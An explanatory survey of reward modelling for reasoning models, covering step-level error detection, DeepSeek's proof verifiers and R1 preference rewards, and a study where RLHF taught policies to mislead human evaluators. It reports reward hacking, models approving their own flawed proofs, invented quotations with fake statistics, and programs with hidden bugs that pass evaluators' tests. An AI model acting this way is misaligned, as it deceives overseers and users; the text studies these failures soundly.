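Researchers have tried to replace human step labels with automatic estimates. A common method has a model complete a partial solution many times and counts how often the completions reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that this measures whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right. A step that contains a false claim can therefore get a good label if the completions correct it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix this by having a language model look for such corrections and count them as failures of the original step.

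Another approach uses no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a judge model reason before it gives a verdict on a whole solution, and rewards it only for the right verdict. A judge that checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training should also strengthen step-checking. This builds on a hope raised by Uesato and colleagues' odd result, that a model can learn to recognise bad steps from verdicts on whole solutions.

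### Traces that change course

DeepSeek's first reason, the difficulty of defining a step, became more serious with reasoning models. Even the tidy solutions in PRM800K include a few awkward cases. One problem asks for an odd number t between 0 and 23 that leaves a remainder of 1 when t(t + 2) is divided by 23. GPT-4 proposed 4, noticed that 4 is even, tried again, got −6, and added 23 to reach the correct answer, 17. An annotator has to decide whether to treat 4 as a guess, which was reasonable, or as a proposed answer, which was wrong. If the annotator marks it wrong, labelling stops five lines before the solution reaches 17.

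*ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19 places per reasoning trace where a model checked a recent step while still working, and another six where it checked its final answer. When the model corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to the correct answer. The rules that worked for PRM800K would end labelling at an error even if the model fixed it a few lines later, and multiplying the step scores would give a successful trace a score near zero because of one abandoned idea. A policy trained on such scores would learn not to try uncertain ideas, or perhaps not to write them down.

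Rewarding every change of course would be no better. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that a small reasoning model wrote for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious reversals that persisted and clustered late. "Wait, that can't be right" may therefore be a good or bad sign depending on what surrounds it, and a label on that step alone cannot record the difference.

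Length adds a problem of simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of steps, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it judges all 200 steps of a trace correctly is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8%. On a flawless trace it would raise four false alarms on average. Finding only the first error is easier, but if that error is at step 50, the judge has to be right 50 times in a row, which happens 36% of the time. To judge all 200 steps correctly in half of all traces, it would need to be right about 99.65% of steps. Real mistakes are not independent. They probably cluster in hard passages, which would leave more traces free of any misjudgement than the calculation suggests. Still, a level of accuracy that would be excellent for a ten-step solution is poor for a long trace.

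### How well models find errors

Measured accuracy is well below 98%. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 traces by early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The traces averaged about 4,400 tokens and covered mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They had too many steps for people to label, and many were trivial, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into an average of 16 sections per trace, each covering one subtask. People with master's degrees or doctorates then marked which sections contained errors.

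The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 40.8%. The best process reward model scored 29.2%, and a version ten times its size did slightly worse. Prompted judges were less accurate on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones. The process reward models, which process traces section by section, were about as accurate on long traces as on short ones, but less accurate than the judges. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models, which is discouraging for using a model to supply its own reward.

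Most judges found calculation errors more easily than errors of strategy. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the wrong solutions in its sample contained no false equation. The models had set up the wrong problem and then solved it correctly, so checking the calculations would not have exposed the mistake.

Newer judges than DeltaBench's have been tested on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent olympiad-level problems and had mathematicians check 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The checking took more than 500 hours. The judges had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on a measure that is high only when a judge is accurate on both correct and flawed solutions. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 on an earlier test with mostly easier problems scored 37.3. Weak judges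 usually failed by marking nearly every step correct, which would make them useless as a reward because almost any solution would pass. The solutions were short, at about nine steps each.

For long outputs, the most recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks through many actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the step where a run had gone wrong. The best result was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and 26.8% on long software tasks. The models were much better at judging whether a run had failed. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy in finding the first error similarly fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs. Both results suggest that when the work is long, a verdict on the whole is more reliable than an attempt to locate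 the error, though software runs are not mathematical arguments.

### Experts grade whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, so a program that matches answers is no help. A model trained on checked answers can also write bad proofs with confidence, because its reward never depended on the argument. DeepSeek returned to the problem in 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems that ask for proofs, generated proofs with an existing model, and had mathematical experts grade a sample of them. Experts graded each proof as a whole on three levels:

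- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap.

The grade applies only to the finished proof, not to the reasoning that came before it. A model can therefore try any number of ideas and abandon them, and no one has to decide whether each one was a mistake.

These grades trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and then gives a score. This makes it a generative reward model, one that writes an assessment before its verdict. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

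1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it keeps to the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert graded 1 earns 0.5, and one that gives it 0 earns nothing.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. If a proof omits a case and the expert gives it 0, the verifier earns the full reward for also giving it 0, even if it justifies that score with an algebra mistake that isn't in the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written assessments too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing faults now lowers the reward. The average quality of the assessments, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss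 of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Because the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the reward, this increase mainly shows that the verifier learned to write assessments that the meta-verifier grades highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. They had noticed that when this model assessed its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof's score and 0.24 on the assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for also giving it 0 and explaining the faults accurately, but nothing for giving it 1. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair the faults before answering.

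As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and human grading became slower. Shao and colleagues replaced human grading in stages. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every assessment that reported a fault. If enough confirmed assessments agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received a score of 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but give no figure.

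Repetition helps because faults are easier to confirm than to find. If one reading catches a flaw only 20% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it less than once in a million. But the readings come from a single model, so if it cannot recognize some kind of flaw, all 64 may miss it and the proof will pass.

Experts graded the final proofs, so the reported results don't depend on the verifier's scores. For each contest problem, the model started with 64 proofs, had each one assessed 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human scored 90. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 assessments. On the problems it failed to solve, the model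 could usually identify the errors in its own proof. The verifier still gives each proof a single score, as the outcome reward models of 2022 did, but it also writes criticisms that locate the errors, which the model can use when it revises.

### Proofs in a formal language

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs written in their own formal languages, and accept a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. Acceptance guarantees that the proof is correct, so it can serve as a verifiable reward without anyone labeling steps or paying experts. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. Formal tools have also begun to replace annotators in training step judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites 2026 work that takes its step labels from such tools.

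By 2026, the need for human graders depended largely on whether a proof was written in formal or ordinary language. For ordinary-language proofs, it also depended on whether someone had already solved the problem. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that when judges had a reference solution, the best cheap open models agreed with pass-or-fail grades about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. A reference solution seems to reduce how capable a judge needs to be.

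Research-level proofs are difficult to grade. In First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, the mathematicians who set the questions graded full proofs (*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, 2026). A false claim in the middle of a proof can be hard to notice because everything after it may still be locally valid. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned referees' reports on 16 of the project's proofs into a test for automatic verifiers. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed, and a verifier gets credit only for giving the right reason, so automatic verifiers are still judged against the experts' reports.

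People have less to check when a proof is formal. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement it is given, so if the original question was mistranslated, Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who understands the question still has to compare it with the formal statement, but that means reading a few lines instead of refereeing the whole argument.

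## DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards added to checked answers

Proof checkers and answer keys can grade only some of what people ask a chatbot to do. DeepSeek met this limit with R1-Zero, which it trained only on problems whose answers a program could check. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also won only 24.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with reference answers.

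R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, started from the same base model but learned from both kinds of reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model first imitated a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then practised on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek next trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples, including some 200,000 for tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek added preference rewards only after that, in a second stage of reinforcement learning.

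### Preference pairs without human judges

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in each of the 66,000 preference pairs used to train the reward model for helpfulness. Its instructions, printed in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, were to write its own answer first, then compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. V3 then considered whether each candidate was helpful, relevant, concise and, where appropriate, creative, before giving one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

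Language models used as judges can favour an answer because of its position. DeepSeek therefore had V3 judge each pair four times, randomly choosing which answer to label A, and averaged the four judgements. It kept only the pairs in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 1.

Suppose "significantly better" counts as 2 points, "slightly better" as 1 and a tie as 0. If a judge ignored quality and always called the first answer slightly better, no pair would pass the filter, because the average could not exceed 1 even if the same answer came first all four times. If the judge always called the first answer significantly better, a pair would pass only when the same answer came first all four times, which happens in one case out of eight.

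The filter also removes pairs in which one answer is better, but only slightly. This makes the labels cleaner but gives the reward model few close comparisons to learn from. In R1's training, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, many of them presumably similar, and the group-relative advantage turned the differences between their scores into updates. The hardest comparisons in reinforcement learning were therefore of the kind that DeepSeek had filtered out of the reward model's training data.

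V3 was a reasonable judge by the standards of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that it scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, and 89.6 when it voted six times. The best GPT-4o version scored 86.7. On the difficult chat pairs, V3 scored 79.8 alone and 82.6 with voting. These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, which may differ from what a particular group of readers would choose.

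People influenced R1 more directly through the examples it imitated. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote others using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek said its policy for tasks without a reliable reward was to have people help create examples and to limit reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

### Scoring the answer but not the reasoning

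The helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final answer. DeepSeek wanted it to measure how useful and relevant the response was while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. A useful reasoning trace may contain wrong guesses, repetition and abandoned plans. A reward model that gives higher scores to clear, concise replies could score such a trace lower, and R1 might then learn to write tidier traces with less useful reasoning.

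For safety, the reward model read the reasoning trace as well as the answer, because harmful content does harm in either place. A refusal is little use if the trace above it contains instructions for making a weapon. DeepSeek trained this reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so it judged one response at a time instead of comparing two.

Training still shapes the trace even when it is left out of the score. GRPO gives the trace the same advantage as the answer, so if a rambling trace happens to precede a good letter, the update makes both more probable. Habits rewarded in the answers can also appear in the trace.

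Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested DeepSeek's choice on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The trained model averaged 42.1 across seven tests when the reward model scored only the answer, and 36.4 when it scored the trace and answer together. Scoring both also lowered the result on the chat test Arena-Hard v2 from 15.9 to 9.2, though scores for following instructions and general knowledge rose slightly. The reward model came from ordinary preference training and probably scored traces poorly. A model trained to assess traces might do better, so the result supports DeepSeek's choice only for reward models that come from ordinary preference training.

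### One reward for mixed training data

DeepSeek gives the reward for the second stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

For mathematics, code and logic, the reasoning reward comes from rules that check the answer and its format. For general requests, the reward model's score takes the place of the correctness check:

general reward = reward model's score + format reward

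Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the response. The sum describes a batch of mixed prompts, so a response to a chat prompt does not need to contain a mathematical answer to be rewarded.

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. A trace with 950 such words out of 1,000 earns 0.95. The reward reflects a human preference, but a program can calculate it. In a test on a smaller model, it kept traces in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, while coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find traces in one language easier to read.

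The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts with preference rewards only in the last 400 because more steps against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. The supplement gives an example from a run of about 700 steps, in which the helpfulness reward rose while the pass rate on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The chart's scale for the pass rate runs only from 28% to 36%, so the fall was probably no more than about eight percentage points.

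DeepSeek attributes the fall to reward hacking, but the chart does not show that the chat answers got worse. The helpfulness reward model had learned only from questions that did not call for reasoning. Updates that improved chat could have damaged the model's programming without exploiting any error in the reward. To distinguish these explanations, people would have to compare chat answers from early and late in the run, as they did with the over-trained Reddit summaries. A better reward model could reduce hacking, but if the model had simply lost programming skill, the obvious remedy would be to add more programming problems to the training mix.

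Either explanation gives a reason to stop early. The KL penalty was weak, so the number of training steps largely determined how far the policy could move. The first stage used a KL coefficient β of 0.001, and the second kept most of its settings. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.01 higher, the formula for the best policy makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The first stage also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not accumulate over the whole run.

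### What the final stage changed

DeepSeek tested the model before and after the second stage of reinforcement learning:

| Test | R1-Zero | Before final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
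| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (code) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |

The chat scores rose most, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Mathematics scores rose by less than two points on both tests. DeepSeek calls the gains in code marginal as well, which fits LiveCodeBench but not the 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating. Using preference rewards for 400 steps, alongside rewards for checked answers, did not produce the decline seen in the longer run.

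Most of the chat gain probably came from the last 400 steps, since the earlier stage of reinforcement learning, on checked answers, had raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. But the table gives scores only from before and after all 1,700 steps. A score from step 1,300 would have separated the effect of the last 400 steps from that of the first 1,300 much better.

Another reason for caution about the chat scores is that R1 was trained on one language model's judgments and tested on another's, under much the same instructions. DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label the training pairs with V3, and a GPT-4 model graded both tests. Any preference that the two models share but readers do not would raise R1's score. Votes from people are better evidence, provided that they do not simply go to the longest and best-formatted answer.

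### Length and style

Early reward models often scored longer responses higher, and the Reddit reward model had shown the same bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes longer responses as a side effect of preference training that brought only marginal gains in preference rankings. Reasoning models also write more as training proceeds, but Lambert treats this as a different case because the extra tokens come with better performance.

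A reward model can pick up the bias from an ordinary pattern in its data. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the training comparisons. A reward model that could see nothing but length would reduce its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

If length had no effect on which answer won, the best gap would be zero. DeepSeek brought its data closer to this case by keeping the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset. The instruction to value concise answers may also have helped.

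Balancing lengths doesn't remove other cues such as headings, bullet points or a confident tone. It also doesn't determine how the reward model will score answers longer than those in its training data. DeepSeek trained the reward model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when scoring the policy's answers. A very long answer would be unlike the training data, and Gao and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the main reason that true reward eventually falls.

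Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, have the same problem. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site has used Elo ratings and, more recently, the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Its "style control" setting is meant to separate the effect of length, formatting and tone from that of content such as accuracy and reasoning.

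A simple way to make this separation is to add style to the formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B))

where σ is the logistic function, s is the strength of each model and γ is the value that voters place on extra length. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes for that reason alone. Without the extra term, the formula credits the wordier model with a lead of 0.41, or about 70 Elo points. With it, the fit can assign the lead to length and give the models equal strength. It can estimate γ because the wordier model sometimes writes the shorter answer, and the votes show whether its advantage then shrinks.

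Style control is an imperfect correction. Some answers are longer because they include something useful. If such answers are common, the estimate of γ will include part of the value of their content, and style control can then remove some of a model's credit for useful content.

On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place in the Arena's style-controlled ranking with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206. Its popularity therefore did not come only from long or neatly formatted answers. People also ask mathematics and programming questions in the Arena, so the ranking does not show how much the preference rewards contributed.

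### Reasoning trained on preferences alone

R1 learned to reason mainly from checked problems and met preference rewards late. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether a model could learn useful reasoning for chat from a preference reward model alone. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, the policy writes a reasoning trace z and then an answer y to a prompt x, and training maximises the average of

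r(x, y)

where r is the reward model's score. The trace does not appear in the reward, as in R1's helpfulness training.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Before this, they trained most of the models on 6,000 examples of a plan followed by an answer, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model that reasoned, they also trained a counterpart that answered without writing out any reasoning first, using the same prompts and reward model. This isolates the effect of reasoning much better than comparing two finished chatbots would.

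With GRPO, they obtained these scores. The chat column averages three tests, and the writing column comes from a test on story chapters:

| Starting model | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning | Writing, no reasoning | Writing, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
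| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Reasoning improved the chat average in all four cases. Results for creative writing were less consistent, and one of the Llama models got worse. On WildBench, one of the chat tests, the first Llama model scored 38.1 with reasoning, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored −10.2. A score of zero means about as good as GPT-4's reference answers. Learning to reason about mathematics evidently did not by itself teach a small model to plan a good reply.

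Prompting a model to think first was not enough either, and lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8. Training changed how the best small model planned. It listed the request's constraints, grouped ideas before filling in details, and went back to revise parts of the plan. The reasoning traces were short compared with those for mathematics, averaging about 260 tokens for the first Llama model. Limiting that model's traces to fewer than 128 tokens lowered its average chat score from 35.4 to 27.2.

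The method depends heavily on the reward model. Replacing the original reward model with a weaker one reduced the first Llama model's chat average to 14.8, while a newer, stronger one raised it to 39.0. But the stronger reward model also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 61.7 to 47.7.

Preference training also made the Llama-Instruct model worse at following exact instructions. It scored 72.3% on IFEval after imitating Gemini's examples and 57.1% after reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which had trouble detecting whether an answer obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas", though a program can check that rule easily. R1's IFEval score rose during its final training stage, and DeepSeek links the rise to the instruction-following data included in that stage.

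To test whether reasoning made reward hacking worse, Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately added an error to the reward. Any answer containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of half a standard deviation. After 70 training steps, 96% of the reasoning model's answers contained the word, compared with 19% for the model without a reasoning trace. Reasoning made the model exploit the error sooner, but the other model caught up by step 100, when both were above 94%.

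Similar signs appeared without a planted error. Answers grew by about the same amount with a reasoning trace (about 170 words) as without one (166). The model without a trace added nearly seven bullet points per answer, and the reasoning model added about three. The reasoning model more often praised its own answer or ended by offering to continue the conversation, habits that word and bullet counts would not capture.

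Language-model judges gave most of the scores. In a blind human ranking of answers to 50 prompts, the reasoning model beat its counterpart 62% of the time. This agrees with the judges' scores, but with so few prompts the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either side, so the result is consistent with an even split. The main runs lasted only 120 steps, so they give little evidence of what happens when optimisation against the reward model continues much longer.

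One of their experiments tested R1's combination on a small scale. They trained the first Llama model on chat prompts, mathematics problems or an equal mixture, for the same number of steps. The mixture scored 24.0% on MATH-500, close to the 24.7% from mathematics alone. On AlpacaEval it scored 39.0, well above the 28.5 from mathematics alone but below the 52.3 from chat alone. The mixed run had only about half as much chat training, which may explain part of the gap. These results suggest that the two rewards can be combined in one run without cancelling each other, though using both leaves less training time for each.

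### From reward-model scores to rubrics

DeepSeek replaced the kind of reward model it had used for R1 when it trained V3.2, released in December 2025. It scored general tasks with a generative reward model and a separate rubric, or written list of criteria, for each prompt. The criteria for a letter of complaint might be that it states the fault, requests a specific remedy and stays polite. The reward model has to assess the letter on these points instead of producing a single score from unstated criteria.

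DeepSeek also trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. In his blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Willison quotes DeepSeek's description of "thousands of steps" of reinforcement learning on this mixture. R1 had only 400 steps with preference rewards. DeepSeek was evidently willing to train for longer with the new reward, but the difference in step count does not prove that the reward was harder to exploit.

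*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and judges its own outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge, so improvements in its reasoning should help with both. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations and makes the scores highly robust, but gives no figures alongside these claims.

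V4 also changed how the two kinds of reward meet. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains, each with its own rewards, and then combined more than ten of them into one model. That model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token, with the objective of minimising

Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the combined model, πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. A specialist in programming can thus finish its training without any updates from a chat reward. DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. It doesn't correct a bad reward, however. If a specialist has learned to flatter or pad its answers, matching its probabilities passes the habit on.

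Using the policy as its own judge also brings back the problem Shao and colleagues had with proofs, where the model tended to approve its own flawed work. V4's judge has rubrics that specify what to look for, but it shares its weights with the writer, so it may still give a high score to an answer containing a mistake that the model cannot recognise.

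## Persuasive wrong answers: an experiment on reading and coding questions

People with only a few minutes to check an answer can also miss its mistakes and approve it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a policy trains on rewards that imitate this kind of judgement. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could check whether the answers people approved were correct. Most RLHF projects can't do this because human approval is their only measure.

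### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

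For reading, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and another against a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 to all others. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

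The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the full passage and three minutes per question. The average passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could only search it for the relevant part. The ten programming evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

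### Higher approval with the same accuracy

Each policy had about 7 billion weights. Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. True accuracy barely changed, but approval rose in all three cases:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
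| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing, not just more common. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

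The evaluators had not become careless. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programmers and for more than 70% of the reading evaluators, but with only ten programmers, the statistical evidence on the coding task is weak (p = 0.049).

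One reading question asked what redirecting money towards open-access journals could do. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, with vague reasoning. After training, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of statistics. The statistics were about national economies, not publishers' income, but an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the model also sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into supporting the other, which evaluators noticed, but after training it stuck to its choice.

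The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied on tests instead. In one case the later program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier program kept its main check in a short separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. In another problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could always give change. The earlier program looked up previous customers who might not exist, a familiar error that evaluators spotted at once. The later program was also wrong, but it avoided that error and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

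### Why a short check favours hidden errors

Suppose a policy is given 100 programming problems and can solve 40 of them. For each of the other 60, it writes a program with either an obvious bug or a hidden one. An obvious bug causes wrong output on half of all ordinary inputs, while a hidden bug causes failures only on very large or unusual inputs. The evaluator has time to try three ordinary inputs. A program with an obvious bug passes all three with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight, while a program with a hidden bug always passes.

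| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40 | 40 |
| Programs with an obvious bug | 56 | 32 |
| Programs with a hidden bug | 4 | 28 |
| Expected approvals | 40 + 7 + 4 = 51 | 40 + 4 + 28 = 72 |

Training raises evaluators' approval of the programs from 51% to 72%, while accuracy stays at 40%. Evaluators approve 18% of the wrong programs before training and 53% after. Training favours hidden bugs because they receive eight times as much reward as obvious ones.

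More time would not necessarily help an evaluator find a hidden bug. Testing six ordinary inputs would expose an obvious bug almost every time, but a program with a hidden bug would still always pass. To find the hidden bug, the evaluator has to think of a different kind of input.

Accuracy stays flat in this example because the policy can't solve the other 60 problems. If it could learn to solve them, correct programs would get the same reward as programs with hidden bugs, and training would make both more likely. The outcome therefore depends on how hard it is to learn to write correct programs compared with programs whose bugs go unnoticed.

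Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward, measured by the right answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased far less than with the earlier reward. This suggests that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing passages

In the reading experiment, the policy had little chance of answering correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training cut the passages off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. An appendix table in the original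 paper lists their inputs without it, but the text never discusses the omission.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The new instructions also described a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

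They also shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the longer passages, and the newer model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

This undermines the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't settle whether the corrected policy would mislead people. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators. A policy's remaining wrong answers can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate, and only human judges could show whether that happened here.

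The programming experiment had milder faults. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to read it, and that many companies also shorten their training inputs. The first point is a reasonable defence of a weak reward, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage too, since without it the policy can only make up a plausible answer.

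The programming result is the better evidence for the mechanism, because the policy could see most of the problems in full. But the reward was a deliberately shallow check, not a model trained on preferences, so we can infer little about commercial chatbots from the size of the effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on their users' reactions have shown this behaviour. Flattery in ChatGPT is the best-known case.

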